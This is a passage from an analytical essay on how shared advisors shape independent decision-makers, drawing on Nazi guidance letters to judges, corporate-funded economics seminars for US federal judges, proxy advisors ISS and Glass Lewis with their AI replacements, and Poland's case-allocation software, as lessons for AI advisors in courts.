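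Schott gives two examples of these talks. Judge Wentzensen gave a stormtrooper leader six months in prison for attacking a former Social Democrat. Rothenberger summoned the judge twice, accused him of damaging relations with the party's regional leader, and threatened to take him off criminal work. Another judge, Wilhelm Öhlckers, refused in 1939 to let prosecutors drop a case against a propaganda ministry official who had knocked down a policeman outside a nightclub. The prosecutors appealed to a chamber whose presiding judge had already read the file privately and promised to agree. Rothenberger's deputy then told Öhlckers that his decision had probably been correct, but the police chief's prestige was at stake.

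In sworn statements made after the war, some Hamburg judges remembered the meetings as helpful and insisted they had made up their own minds. Schott thinks most no longer felt free. Judges making such statements had good reason to play down either their obedience or the pressure, depending on whom they wanted to protect.

Rothenberger became Thierack's deputy at the ministry in 1942. In a memorandum that year he proposed a "Judge of the Führer", who would convey Hitler's will to judges and, if asked, give them binding answers to political, economic or legal questions in a current trial. Judges can now consult an AI model during a trial in a similar way, but its answers do not bind them.

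National officials used methods similar to Hamburg's. According to *Gelenkte Justiz*, the acting minister, Franz Schlegelberger, told Hitler in May 1942 that he had summoned all the appeal court presidents and chief prosecutors and made them personally responsible for steering individual cases. Thierack later asked Roland Freisler, the president of the People's Court, which tried political crimes, to look at every charge and to have a "confidential and convincing discussion" with the judge where the state's interests required it.

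The ministry also wrote "guidance letters" to individual appeal courts. Klemm, who succeeded Rothenberger, testified at Nuremberg that officials collected sentences they considered too mild and, if a district produced enough of them, wrote to its court president. A letter to Stuttgart listed 12 judgments and named the judges. In testimony held at the Mazal Library, Klemm maintained that the names only showed that the leniency was not one judge's doing, since different panels had passed nine of the sentences. As a defendant, he had every reason to make this sound harmless. The letters resembled the alerts that Chinese court software sends when a judgment deviates from similar cases.

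### The threats behind the advice

On 26 April 1942, five months before the first letter, Hitler complained to the Reichstag about a five-year sentence for a man whose wife had died after years of abuse. He announced that he would dismiss judges "who evidently do not understand the demand of the hour". The Reichstag confirmed the same day that he could remove anyone from office without the usual procedures. Rothenberger called the effect on judges "absolutely crushing". Oeschey, a Nazi judge whom the Nuremberg tribunal later tried, had never believed in politically neutral judges. But even he complained to his brother that the authorities were now telling judges how to decide individual cases. He wrote that even the most "camouflaged form" could not hide that this was a directive.

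The government rarely carried out the threat formally. Graver reports in *Why Adolf Hitler Spared the Judges* (2018) that the authorities began only five cases to remove judges between 1932 and 1941, all over conduct outside the courtroom. A 1937 law let the government force officials to retire if they did not support the regime, but it could not force a judge to retire because of his rulings. A month after his Reichstag speech, Hitler told party leaders to leave the courts alone. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, no judge lost his post explicitly for ignoring the letters.

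Officials also punished judges in less formal ways. In March 1941 Hitler objected to a court in Lüneburg that had found extenuating circumstances in the case of a Polish farmhand. Within five days Schlegelberger had sent a circular about the mistake to every criminal judge and prosecutor, and the ministry had replaced all three judges on the panel. Seidel's punishment for the coffee ruling took longer. The Nazi party expelled him, and the party court held that he should have consulted the ministry before ruling, which made failing to ask for advice an offence in itself. His court president twice refused to transfer him, but the ministry moved him to civil cases. He therefore lost his exemption from military service, and the army called him up. He survived the war.

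A judge who resisted might still fail to save the defendant. In 1941 a court gave Markus Luftgas, a Jew, two and a half years in prison for hoarding eggs. Hitler wanted him dead, and Schlegelberger handed him to the Gestapo for execution.

The letters could reach every judge without new appointments, which made them far easier to use than the Hungarian method. But the pressure to follow them came from transfers, reversals, the court presidents' power over their colleagues, and the police. That pressure also depended on judges knowing what the minister wanted, because nobody can be frightened into following an instruction they do not know exists. A government that secretly steered an AI advisor could not rely on such pressure. It would have to persuade judges who believed the advice was neutral, unless it also made them justify departing from the advice.

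### Did the letters change sentences?

The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum concludes that the letters put pressure on judges to take the easiest course and follow the examples. This is plausible, but the museum gives no sentencing figures to support it. Historians broadly agree that most judges served the regime loyally, though they have disagreed about why.

Early post-war accounts, often by former judges, portrayed the courts as victims of relentless pressure. From the late 1960s, researchers showed that judges had kept more freedom to decide than they admitted, and began to portray them as perpetrators. Since the mid-1980s, historians have relied more on court files and less on either label, though Schott still complained in 2001 that there were few sound empirical studies of how the courts had decided cases. Graver finds both fear and conviction among the judges. A former judge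 compiled the best-known collection of judges who resisted, to restore the profession's reputation. It covers a little over 500 of the more than 15,000 people who served as judges under the Nazis.

The regime had also changed who was on the bench long before 1942. In Prussia, the largest German state, it removed about 850 of some 6,500 judges and prosecutors, according to AHEC's *Law and the Holocaust*, a teaching text. About a third of those removed were Jewish. Most of those who stayed were conservatives rather than Nazis, but they had seen their colleagues removed.

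The letters' effect is even harder to isolate because other pressure on judges came first. In March 1942 Schlegelberger assured Hitler that constant instructions and heavier statutory penalties had already led to far fewer objectionable sentences. He was defending himself to Hitler, who was furious, so the claim is weak evidence of a real fall, but it does show that judges were already under pressure. Hitler's speech followed in April, the summons to the court presidents in May and Thierack's appointment in August. If sentences became harsher that winter, any of these could have been the cause. Both death sentences that Thierack praised in October were passed before the letters existed, and he wrote that most judges already understood what the times required.

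Some evidence suggests that the Judges' Letters did not work very well. Klemm's guidance letters date from after Rothenberger's departure. By then the ministry had been circulating model judgments for more than a year, but courts in Hamburg and Stuttgart were still passing sentences it thought too mild. The ministry asked the chief Reich prosecutor to consider challenging some of these sentences. Klemm testified that the prosecutor declined and that Thierack accepted this (Mazal Library).

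Measuring the effect of the advice alone would require similar judges who did not receive it. The ministry sent the letters to every court and excluded only a few judges whom it already distrusted, so they make a poor comparison. A historian with enough court files could compare changes in sentences for blackout theft, which the first letter covered, with changes for offences that Thierack discussed only later. But Thierack probably chose blackout theft because Hitler was already angry about it, so other pressure on judges could also explain any difference. Hitler had complained to Schlegelberger about a blackout sentence in 1941, and Schlegelberger had promised to instruct the appeal court presidents and chief prosecutors again.

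## The Manne seminars: one course for US federal judges

An economics course for US federal judges provides a better test of what advice can do without threats than the Judges' Letters do. In 1976 Henry Manne, a law professor, began inviting judges to a free course of about two weeks at a resort. He had no power over their careers. The judges attended in different years, so researchers can compare those who had taken the course with those who had not yet gone. Ash, Chen and Naidu made this comparison in *Ideas Have Consequences* (2026) and found that judges ruled differently after the course.

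By 1990 about 40 per cent of sitting federal judges had taken the course, according to Butler's *The Manne Programs in Economics for Federal Judges* (1999). Butler is a close friend of Manne's and used to direct the programme, though he resigned in anger.

### Two weeks of economics

The first class met in Key Largo, Florida, in November 1976. Manne had hoped for 25 judges, but only 19 came. Every federal judge with life tenure could apply, and when there were more applicants than places the following year, Manne admitted judges in the order they applied. He wanted to avoid any suspicion that he was recruiting judges whom particular donors hoped to reach.

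The course covered supply and demand, competition, monopoly, property rights and some statistics. It mostly left out the law, and when judges asked how to use what they had learned, Manne's stock answer was "that's your problem". The 1991 class had 14 sessions of three and a half hours each. Armen Alchian, a free-market economist who taught on the course for about two decades, led five of them. Manne also told instructors to spread out at meals to turn the conversation at each table to economics.

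Companies and pro-business foundations paid for the seminars. Ash and colleagues report that Manne recalled writing to 11 large companies, with a heavy emphasis on antitrust law, and receiving $10,000 from each. By 1980 the programme had 105 corporate contributors, including Exxon, General Motors and Pfizer.

### How the study works

Ash and colleagues follow the same judges over time. For example, if one judge on an appeal court attended in 1979 and another in 1983, only the first had taken the course by 1981. If only the first judge's votes have changed since 1979, the course is a likely cause, because other events on that court would have affected both judges. Courts assign cases largely at random, so the two judges should also get a similar mix of cases. Earlier research had cast doubt on random assignment in four of the appeal courts, but the main results hold when those courts are excluded.

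In simplified form, the calculation is:

outcome = judge's own average + average for that court and year + γ × attended + error

"Attended" is 0 before the course and 1 afterwards, so γ is the change that follows attendance. When the outcome is a vote, γ is the course's pull. The main analysis leaves out judges who never attended, because their writing and voting already differed from future attenders' and were changing differently.

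To measure economic language, Ash and colleagues start with 11 terms typical of economic analysis of law, such as "externalities", "transaction costs" and "cost-benefit". Judges rarely use these exact terms, so counting them would give mostly zeros. Instead, an algorithm represents each word as a list of numbers, based on the words that tend to appear near it. "Markets" is closer to "economics" than "constitution" is. An opinion scores highly if its words are close to the 11 terms, even if it uses none of them.

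### What changed after the course

The estimates below come from the accepted manuscript. "Near attendance" means roughly five or six years before or after the course. Standard errors are in brackets, and an estimate smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

| Outcome | Near attendance | All years |
|---|---|---|
| Economic language in appeal opinions, in standard deviations | +0.36 (0.13) | +0.03 (0.10) |
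| Appeal votes against labour and environmental agencies, in points | +15.7 (6.7) | +17.2 (4.8) |
| Conservative appeal votes in economic cases, in points | +30.4 (13.0) | +5.1 (7.0) |
| Conservative appeal votes in other cases, in points | +5.9 (7.4) | +2.8 (4.8) |
| Trial judges' use of prison, all crimes, in points | +6.1 (2.8) | not estimated |
| Trial judges' use of prison, non-drug crimes, in points | +8.0 (3.3) | not estimated |
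| Trial judges' use of prison, drug crimes, in points | +4.7 (5.2) | not estimated |

Sentences also became about 20 per cent longer, an estimate that falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The change in language was larger before 1987, when these ideas were newer to judges, at about half a standard deviation. It then faded, possibly because others were learning the same vocabulary at law school.

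The votes against agencies matter most here because they concern a field that the law-and-economics movement had criticised. In 1993 one graduate of the course, Judge Grady Jolly, rejected an order by the Environmental Protection Agency for a new water supply after groundwater contamination. He called the order "arbitrary and capricious" and wanted to deter the agency from unrestrained spending. In 1999 Jolly wrote to Butler that the courses had helped give him a principled basis for deciding close cases. This makes the influence plausible, though we cannot tell from one judgment how he would have ruled without the course.

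An effect of 16 points would be about three times the 5 points assumed in the invented example of an AI advisor, but the true figure may well be lower. According to the study's appendix, judges voted against these agencies 87 per cent of the time on average, and those who later attended started only about 4 points below those who never did. That leaves barely enough room for a 16-point rise. Including judges who never attended in the comparison lowers the estimate to about 10 points. The estimate also loses statistical significance if each case has equal weight, rather than each judge's year. On a panel of three, one changed vote alters the result only when the other two judges disagree.

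The figure of 30 points for economic cases is even less reliable. Experts had classified votes as liberal or conservative in only about 5 per cent of cases, which left 800 votes from around the time judges attended. With all years included, the estimate drops to 5 points, which is smaller than its standard error, so the true effect could be zero. Ash and colleagues use this lower figure to suggest that the course could explain a tenth of the rise in conservative voting from the mid-1970s to the early 2000s. They multiply 5 points by the share of judges who attended, 40 per cent, to get 2 points of a 20-point rise.

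Later versions of the study give less support to some of its earlier claims. In a 2017 draft, Ash and coauthors reported that the trained judges' colleagues also began to use more economic language, but the later manuscript contains little evidence of this. The abstract of their 2022 working paper listed more lenient antitrust rulings among the effects. The later manuscript includes only about 100 antitrust cases from around the time judges attended, with mostly inconclusive results, and the published abstract no longer mentions antitrust.

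### Did the course cause the changes?

Judges chose to attend, and Republican appointees were somewhat more likely to go. This alone does not undermine the study, because it compares each judge before and after the course. A more serious worry is that some judges might have signed up because they were already turning against regulation.

The waiting list helps with this because late applicants to a full course had to wait for a later class, so the year a judge attended depended partly on luck. Neither the appointing president's party nor the judge's earlier record in language or agency cases predicted the year of attendance. In three of the four main versions of the analysis, however, future attenders' votes on agencies were already shifting in the three years before they went. The shift disappears under some reasonable adjustments, but Ash and colleagues concede that they cannot fully rule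 out that judges chose when to attend because their views were changing.

The sentencing result holds up when the comparison includes judges who never attended, and when every case counts equally. But it has a different weakness. The data begin in 1992, and Butler reports that applications had begun to decline in the late 1980s. Only 14 judges attended in 1993. With places to spare, judges could choose their year, so the argument from the waiting list no longer applies.

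Ash and colleagues suggest that the effect was weaker for drug crimes because instructors such as Milton Friedman favoured legalising drugs. But Friedman stopped teaching on the course after its first few years, long before these judges attended. The two estimates are also too imprecise to show that the effect differed for drug crimes.

The course probably changed how some judges voted, though by how much is uncertain. The study also cannot predict how the judges who did not attend would have responded to it.

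### Learning or capture?

Manne's defenders see these results as evidence of education. Robert Carter, a trial judge who called himself a social progressive, thought the instructors had "Neanderthal views on race and social policy". He still attended three programmes, and wrote that they had taught him to weigh the cost of a social good against the gain. Ruth Bader Ginsburg praised the courses too. Baye and Wright (2011), whom Ash and colleagues cite, found that parties were less likely to appeal antitrust decisions by judges with this kind of training. If judges had previously ignored the costs of regulation, some change in their rulings would be a sign of learning.

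What judges learn depends on who chooses the syllabus. One of the centre's early annual reports promised to avoid the "monotonous political liberalism" of academic economics. Paul Samuelson, the best-known liberal on the faculty, joked that he was there for ideological balance, then lectured mostly on finance and free trade. George Priest, a regular instructor, recalled that Manne provided little balance and confined the liberal economists to harmless topics. Judges who took the course did not use more statistical language afterwards, and other judges did not cite their opinions more often. Ash and colleagues point out that a course based on more recent economics, which relies more on evidence and less on simple price theory, would be quite different.

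So accurate teaching can still move decisions in a direction that suits the people paying for it. Whether this is capture or legitimate guidance depends partly on how much control the organisers had, and they had little. Manne could not change a lesson because a donor had a case coming up, and he could not know which cases his students would hear. The curriculum included little criminal law, yet sentences became harsher, which did not obviously benefit donors such as oil companies. By contrast, whoever controls an AI advisor could change its advice on a single statute while a case was pending.

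The course was also fairly open to scrutiny. Newspapers wrote about its teachers and donors, and litigants could challenge a judgment's efficiency arguments on appeal. Judges could easily do without the course, but of the 364 active and senior judges who had completed the basic course by August 1998, 220 had also chosen to take the advanced course in quantitative methods.

The Manne programme is therefore good evidence that one voluntary source can influence many independent judges without threatening any of them. It is weaker evidence that ideas alone can do this, because the course also offered rewards. Judges could bring their families to a beach hotel, and they made friends with the teachers and other judges. Ash and colleagues find that trial judges who attended became more likely to win promotion to an appeal court, at least under Republican presidents. Republican appointees who attended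 were also more likely to join the Federalist Society, a network of conservative lawyers.

### Who may pay for a judge's education

The seminars' funding caused trouble early on. In January 1980 the *Washington Post* ran a front-page story about corporations funding seminars for judges. That August the judiciary's ethics committee ruled that free attendance was a gift that judges could accept and report. It said they should not attend if a sponsor was involved, or likely to be involved, in litigation related to the seminar's subjects. Butler reports that Manne also agreed to pay the judges' direct expenses from foundation money and use corporate donations for overheads and other programmes. This made the accounts look better, but companies still helped fund the centre.

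A public-interest law clinic at Georgetown University then asked the judiciary to investigate. The committee's chairman, Judge Howard Markey, refused, saying that investigating a private educational institution would raise serious questions about academic freedom and free speech.

The judiciary still takes much the same view. U.S. Courts' *Guide to Judiciary Policy* says that nobody should limit judges' access to knowledge or censor their right to seek it. It adds that the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' own training and research body, will probably never have enough money to meet every judge's needs. This is a good argument against banning private courses, but a weaker one for letting litigants' donors pay for judges' hotel stays, since judges can read Friedman's work at home.

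The policy relies on disclosure. Since 2007, most private organisers who pay judges' expenses above a set threshold have had to publish their topics, speakers and funders. A judge must check that they have done so and file a report within 30 days of the seminar. But an organiser that pays from general revenue, or from gifts not raised for educating judges, need only name itself. A company can therefore support a law school that teaches judges without being named as a funder.

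The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation, identified 185 federal judges, about 11 per cent of the total, who reported attending such seminars between July 2008 and 2012. ExxonMobil, Shell and Pfizer each sponsored 54 seminars. The Center also found that disclosure reports were often incomplete, missing or hard to find. NPR's *When judges get free trips to luxury resorts, disclosure is spotty* (2024) reported that dozens of judges had failed to disclose their trips fully. Speakers at the events included a far-right German politician and members of a group that brings lawsuits against environmental laws, according to a WKMS broadcast transcript (2024).

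Manne's centre moved to George Mason University in 1986, and the university's law school still teaches judges. The Capitol Forum's *Dozens of Federal Judges Attended Antitrust Seminars Hosted by Big Tech-Funded Group* (2025) described seminars that one of the school's organisations held in places such as Hawaii and Portugal.

Conservatives now make the same complaint about environmental groups. In November 2026 the House Judiciary Committee held a hearing that its Republican members titled *A Climate of Bias* (2026). Fisher (2026) reported in *House GOP* that they accused activists and lawyers seeking large fees of using seminars and guides to influence judges without disclosing their interests. The funder of at least one climate seminar is on the public record. U.S. Courts' *Report of Privately Funded Seminars* (2026) shows that the Environmental Law Institute paid for an event in North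 Carolina in October 2025, where a speaker from the institute's Climate Judiciary Project taught "Climate Litigation 101".

The courts' own training is also in dispute. In July, Senator Marsha Blackburn demanded answers about judges' climate education after President Trump revived scrutiny of a Federal Judicial Center manual, as Deese reported in *Blackburn demands answers on judicial climate manual tied to China-linked group* (2026). Replacing private seminars with official ones would remove the donors, but someone would still have to choose what judges learn.

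## Proxy advisors: two firms that advise most large shareholders

Proxy advisors are firms that tell investment funds how to vote at shareholder meetings. Two American firms, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, dominate the business. Proxy advisors advise on each decision, much as an AI model does when a judge asks it about a case, whereas Henry Manne's teachers did not know which cases their students would hear.

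Proxy advisors' clients are fund managers, who are private fiduciaries rather than officials. They must act in the interest of the people whose money they manage, and they may delegate research in ways that a judge may not. But the law expects each manager to decide separately for its own clients, and a great many of them consult the same two firms. Researchers can count the managers' votes, so they can measure a shared advisor's influence more directly than anyone has with judges' training or the Judges' Letters.

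### Why funds buy recommendations

Shareholders elect a company's directors and vote on mergers, executive pay and proposals from other shareholders. Most vote by proxy, without attending the meeting. Institutions such as mutual funds and pension funds own 70 per cent of the shares in listed US companies and vote 91 per cent of them, according to *The Big Thumb on the Scale* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2018). Individuals own the other 30 per cent and vote only 29 per cent of them. On those figures, institutions cast nearly nine of every ten votes.

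Few large shareholders could study every question they vote on. The asset manager Vanguard voted on nearly 169,000 items in 2018. A fund that investigates one company's pay plan pays the whole cost but shares any benefit with all the company's other shareholders. An advisor can do the work once and sell it to hundreds of clients, which also makes it hard for a small new advisor to compete.

Regulation added to the demand. In 1988 the US Department of Labor declared that pension managers had to vote in the exclusive interest of the plan's members, and in 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, adopted a similar rule for investment managers. Many managers concluded that they had to vote on everything. SEC staff then indicated, in letters since withdrawn, that managers could avoid a conflict of interest by outsourcing the vote to a proxy advisor.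 In a January 2026 speech, *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, the director of the SEC's investment management division conceded that these rules and letters may have led managers to treat bought advice as a legal safe harbour. A judge who worries about criticism might likewise rely on an officially approved AI model for protection.

Shu estimates in *The proxy advisory industry* that by 2021 ISS had 48 per cent of the market and Glass Lewis 42 per cent, measured by the assets of the funds they advised. Shu worked out each mutual fund's advisor from the formatting of the voting records the fund filed with the SEC. ISS has more than 1,500 institutional clients, which vote at 50,000 meetings around the world, according to *Creating Controversy in Proxy Voting Advice* (2026).

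### A cut-off that separates the advice from the company

Votes closely follow ISS's recommendations, but that could be because ISS and its clients dislike the same things, as ISS itself has argued. To measure the influence of the advice, researchers need to compare companies that are alike in every respect except ISS's recommendations.

*The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms* (Malenko and Shen, 2016) found such companies in the 2010 and 2011 votes on executive pay. These "say-on-pay" votes are not binding, but many US companies had to hold them from 2011. ISS examined a company's pay practices in depth if its one-year and three-year shareholder returns were both below the industry median. If either return was above the median, the company usually avoided close scrutiny.

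A company just below the cut-off is much like one just above it. The median depends on the share prices of a whole industry on a particular day, so an executive can hardly control which side the company falls on. But the company below gets the closer examination and is therefore more likely to get a negative recommendation.

Malenko and Shen's graphs show negative recommendations becoming about 20 percentage points more common just below the cut-off, while average support for the pay plans falls by about 5 points. Only one company in five received different advice because of the rule, so those companies must account for the whole drop:

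5 points ÷ 0.20 = 25 points

The formal analysis compares 403 companies within 5 percentage points of the cut-off. It estimates that the rate of negative recommendations rises from 10 to 25 per cent at the cut-off, and again finds that a negative recommendation from ISS reduces support by about 25 percentage points, which means ISS moved about a quarter of the votes.

Malenko and Shen checked whether anything else changed at the cut-off. Executives' pay and other company characteristics did not jump there. Support for pay plans did not jump there in 2012 either, after ISS had dropped the rule, which suggests that investors were not using the same cut-off themselves.

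The estimate is well known but not very precise. Of the 403 companies, 175 were below the cut-off, so a 15-point rise is only about 26 extra negative recommendations. The result is significant at the 5 per cent level, but a true effect half as large would also fit the data. The estimate covers only votes on pay at companies near the cut-off, in two years. ISS's closer examination may also have given clients a more critical report to read, in which case the 25 points measure the effect of its arguments as well as its recommendation.

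In the full sample of 2,020 votes, pay plans won 93.2 per cent support on average when ISS backed them and 68.9 per cent when it did not. This gap of 24.3 percentage points is about as large as the estimated effect of the advice. If ISS had merely been identifying plans that well-informed investors already disliked, the gap should have been larger than the effect. Malenko and Shen suggest that large shareholders do research on each company while ISS applies general rules, so the two often reach different conclusions.

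An influence of 25 points is five times the figure in the invented example of an AI advisor for judges. Applying it to courts would be a mistake, because a fund has little reason to care about most of its votes and doesn't have to explain them in a written judgment. The differences between companies may apply better. ISS had more influence at companies where many institutions held small stakes or traded often, which gave them less reason to do their own research. By the same logic, a judge would rely most on an advisor in routine cases, where a shared advisor's influence accumulates.

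Shareholders rejected only 29 of the 256 pay plans that ISS opposed, and none that it supported. But ISS's opposition could still put pressure on a company whose plan passed. Malenko and Shen cite research finding that more than 70 per cent of US companies changed their pay policies after at least 30 per cent of votes went against them. ISS also warned that it might oppose directors who failed to respond adequately to a vote with less than 70 per cent support.

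### Voting automatically

Both firms also run the electronic platforms through which many funds vote. A fund can have its ballots filled in with the advisor's recommendations and submitted unless somebody objects. Critics call this robo-voting.

*Should We Worry About Robo-Voting?*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by the economists John Matsusaka and Chong Shu, covers more than 65 million votes by 14,582 mutual funds between 2008 and 2021. They counted a fund family (all the funds of one manager) as a robo-voter if at least 99 per cent of its votes in a year matched the recommendations of ISS, Glass Lewis or the company's management. In 2021, 22 per cent of families robo-voted with ISS, 4 per cent with Glass Lewis and 6 per cent with management. Raising the threshold to 99.9 per cent reduced the total from about a third of families to a fifth.

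These families tend to be small. Together they cast only about 2 per cent of the votes in recent years, and they could have decided the result in fewer than 2 per cent of elections. An earlier count on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance found that 114 institutions managing over $5 trillion voted in lockstep with one of the two firms in 2020, but a manager's total assets are a poor guide to how many votes it casts. Matsusaka and Shu's figure is probably too low, because their data exclude pension funds and don't capture funds that study a few important issues and automate everything else.

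Fully automated voting is therefore much too rare among mutual funds to explain a 25-point effect. Most of ISS's influence must come from pension funds or from managers who sometimes depart from its advice. A rule against robo-voting would not affect those managers, just as a rule against judges copying an AI model's draft would not affect a judge who reads the draft and usually agrees with it.

The voting platform also seems to influence votes. Among investors who subscribe to both firms, Shu found that those who voted through ISS's system agreed with ISS's recommendations 13 percentage points more often, and those who used Glass Lewis's system agreed with Glass Lewis 19 points more often. Convenience may not explain the whole difference, since investors may prefer the platform of the firm they already agree with. But these investors had both sets of advice, and many apparently followed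 whichever was already on the ballot. In 2019 the SEC considered making the firms disable pre-filled ballots, but it decided against it.

### The advisors' reply: clients choose the policy

The firms say they carry out their clients' wishes. At an SEC meeting in 2018, ISS's chief executive said that the firm followed clients' own policies for 87 per cent of the shares it voted on their behalf. Glass Lewis's chief executive said that at least 80 per cent of its voting was customised.

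*Custom Proxy Voting Advice* (Hu, Malenko and Zytnick, 2024) uses data from a major proxy advisor to study how funds use tailored voting policies. About 80 per cent of the funds in the sample received tailored recommendations, which differed from the standard ones on over 20 per cent of ballots, according to the European Corporate Governance Institute's summary, *Custom Proxy Advice and the Architecture of Shareholder Voice*. Before the voting season, a fund tells the advisor what it wants, such as a stricter line on climate or more tolerance for directors who sit on many boards. The advisor turns this into rules and applies them to each ballot, and the fund can override the result. Funds can also buy ready-made themed policies.

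The advisors also respond to disagreement from investors. Shu found that they were more likely to change their position on a director or an issue such as climate after many investors voted against their previous advice.

None of this accounts for the cut-off study's finding that investors' votes changed at an industry's median return, since their preferences did not change there. A fund may have chosen ISS because it liked ISS's general approach, and still have had no view on the particular pay plan until it adopted ISS's.

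Tailoring is a good remedy for a one-size-fits-all policy, but it does much less to prevent errors or hidden steering, because the advisor still reads the company's documents, establishes the facts and writes the rules. If its analysts misread a pay plan, clients with tailored policies may repeat the mistake along with everyone else. If someone at the firm changed how it applied the rules, a client would have to redo the analysis to notice. A court that let each judge set preferences in a shared AI model would have the same problem. The preferences themselves would also be a problem, because a judge is not supposed to have a personal version of the law, whereas a fund is entitled to its own view on climate policy.

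There is some evidence that outsiders exploit automatic voters. Matsusaka and Shu (2022) used data from 2004 to 2017 to compare the effect of advice with the effect of being informed about a vote. Glass Lewis's advice generally moved funds in the direction that information would have moved them, while ISS's advice more often moved them the other way. They offer "suggestive evidence" that this was because socially responsible investors pressed ISS to slant its recommendations to influence its automatic followers' votes. If this is right, it is close to capture, but the evidence is only suggestive and the conclusion depends on how one defines an informed vote. ISS also has a commercial conflict of interest because it sells consulting services to companies.

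### Pressure from the government

Proxy advice is concentrated in two firms, which makes them influential but also easy to pressure. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against "foreign-owned and politically-motivated" proxy advisors. It told the SEC to consider making them register as investment advisers and disclose more about their methods and conflicts of interest, especially on diversity and environmental issues. The SEC must also consider whether funds that follow the same advisor could count as a group acting together, which would bring extra disclosure duties. *Robo-Voting* (2025) reported that an SEC commissioner had raised that possibility days before the order.

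The Federal Trade Commission was also reportedly investigating whether two proxy advisors had broken antitrust law by giving advice on politically charged topics for ideological reasons, according to PYMNTS's *SEC to Propose Corporate Governance Rules to Stop ‘Weaponization of Shareholder Proposals’*. Republican state officials have targeted ISS and Glass Lewis over their diversity and environmental policies, Banking Dive reported.

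Glass Lewis had already partly given way. In October 2025 it announced that it would stop issuing a single standard recommendation on each vote and would instead offer four perspectives, oriented towards management, governance, activism or sustainability (The Irish Times' *Glass Lewis to end benchmark voting recommendations on proxy issues* (2025)). It cited the growing split between American and European investors. A spokesperson also said that "the whole geopolitical environment is attached to this" (Reuters, quoted in Mayer Brown's *Glass Lewis Announces End to Benchmark Recommendations* (2025)). ISS had recently launched research without voting recommendations (Governance Intelligence's *Glass Lewis to ditch ‘benchmark’ or ‘house’ policies from 2027* (2025)).

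Politicians who disliked how thousands of funds voted could put pressure on two companies instead of persuading the funds, and one of the companies changed its product. This is a warning for courts, because a government that could put the same pressure on the supplier of judges' AI models could influence rulings without contacting any judge. The American campaign was at least public, and it pushed Glass Lewis to offer more views rather than a different single one.

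Glass Lewis has postponed the change from January to September 2027, so companies whose financial year ends in December will not see the new reports until spring 2028, according to *Glass Lewis Ending Benchmark Vote Recommendations Next Fall* (2026) by Meridian, an executive pay consultancy. Meridian expects the change to have little effect on votes about pay and directors, because Glass Lewis's clients already use its research with their own policies.

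The SEC has meanwhile made it easier for fund managers not to vote. Its *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers*, published on 2 December 2026, confirms that managers of index funds and similar products may agree with clients to abstain or not vote at all. They may also use mirror voting, which copies how other shareholders voted, or let the fund's investors choose. The next day the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, urged managers to rely less on any single source of advice (EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026)).

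Some of these options could strengthen the advisors. If a large index manager with its own research team stops voting, the funds that follow ISS will cast a larger share of the remaining votes. Mirror voting would then multiply the effect by casting the manager's shares in the same proportions. Letting investors choose how their shares are voted is more promising. *The Proxy Voting Choice Revolution* (Brav, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how the largest managers have begun to give up some of their power in this way. But investors who pick from a set of voting policies still depend on whoever put the set together.

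### Replacing the advisors with AI

In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management arm replaced both advisors with Proxy IQ, an internal AI platform. Fortune (2026) called this the first such move by a major asset manager. The bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, had long complained about the firms' "undue influence". Wells Fargo has announced a similar change, and the two banks together manage more than $7 trillion (Lux, 2026, *Proxy Advisors*). The SEC's investment management director has encouraged the trend and predicted that AI agents will read hundreds of company filings and recommend votes "pretty much, for free".

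*Staying Alive* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy Teneo of shareholder meetings at the large companies in the S&P 500 index in the first half of 2026, concludes that ISS's influence has not waned. Directors whom ISS opposed in uncontested elections received 12.6 percentage points less support than those it backed, compared with 13.3 points in 2025 and 18.1 in 2023. ISS opposed fewer pay plans than in 2025, but the votes against the plans it opposed grew. These are correlations, though, and if ISS now opposes only the worst pay plans, investors might have voted against them anyway.

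It is still unclear whether in-house AI will spread influence more widely or move it to other suppliers. JPMorgan's switch does spread it in one respect, because a manager that writes its own voting policy no longer depends on ISS's. But a fund could also give a model somebody else's policy. *Beyond Bias* (2026) tested almost exactly this by giving a large language model ISS's published guidelines, the text of shareholder proposals and management's replies, and telling it to recommend a vote for or against. ECGI's *Can AI Be an Unbiased Proxy Advisor* explains that the purpose was to create a benchmark for detecting bias in ISS's advice. The model agreed closely with ISS in most cases. A fund that replaced its ISS subscription with such a tool would therefore still follow ISS's rules and vote much as before.

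The same experiment suggests a way to check a shared advisor. If the advisor publishes its rules, an outsider can cheaply apply them with a different model and investigate the cases where the results differ from the advisor's recommendations. This works for ISS because its guidelines are public and its recommendations often reach the press. Courts could do something similar only if they recorded the advice their judges received.

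Small funds will probably gain the least independence. They have less reason to do their own research and are unlikely to build anything like Proxy IQ, so they will presumably buy a finished AI tool or ask a general-purpose model. If most of those tools run on a few companies' models, as Kolt expects of legal AI, control over the advice will pass from two proxy advisors to a few AI developers. A fund would know its own instructions to the model but would have to compare several suppliers' answers to see what the developer had trained into it. Funds must disclose their votes, which could reveal the change. If they also disclosed which model they used, researchers could test whether funds whose tools share a base model vote more alike than funds with similar policies but different models.

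## Poland: a ministry's software that assigns cases to judges

Poland's courts use software to choose which judge will hear a case. The Ministry of Justice developed this software, the System Losowego Przydziału Spraw (SLPS, the "system for the random allocation of cases"), and writes the rules for it. SLPS does not advise judges, but it raises one of the same worries as a shared advisor, because many independent judges depend on a single tool that the executive controls. Polish judges have challenged their courts' allocation of cases before the Court of Justice of the EU, so there is now some law on what a ministry must do when it runs software for the courts.

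### What a random draw prevents

Hungary showed how much a government can gain if a friendly court president picks the judge, and a random draw takes that choice away. Suppose a court has 20 judges, and one of them is loyal to the government and raises its chance of winning by 50 percentage points. If the court president picks the judge, the government gets all 50 points. If the court draws lots, the loyal judge gets the case one time in 20, and the average gain is much smaller:

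50 points × 1/20 = 2.5 points

The draw does not make the loyal judge fairer, and it helps much less once a government has filled the court with loyal judges. If 15 of 20 judges were loyal, the average gain would be 37.5 points.

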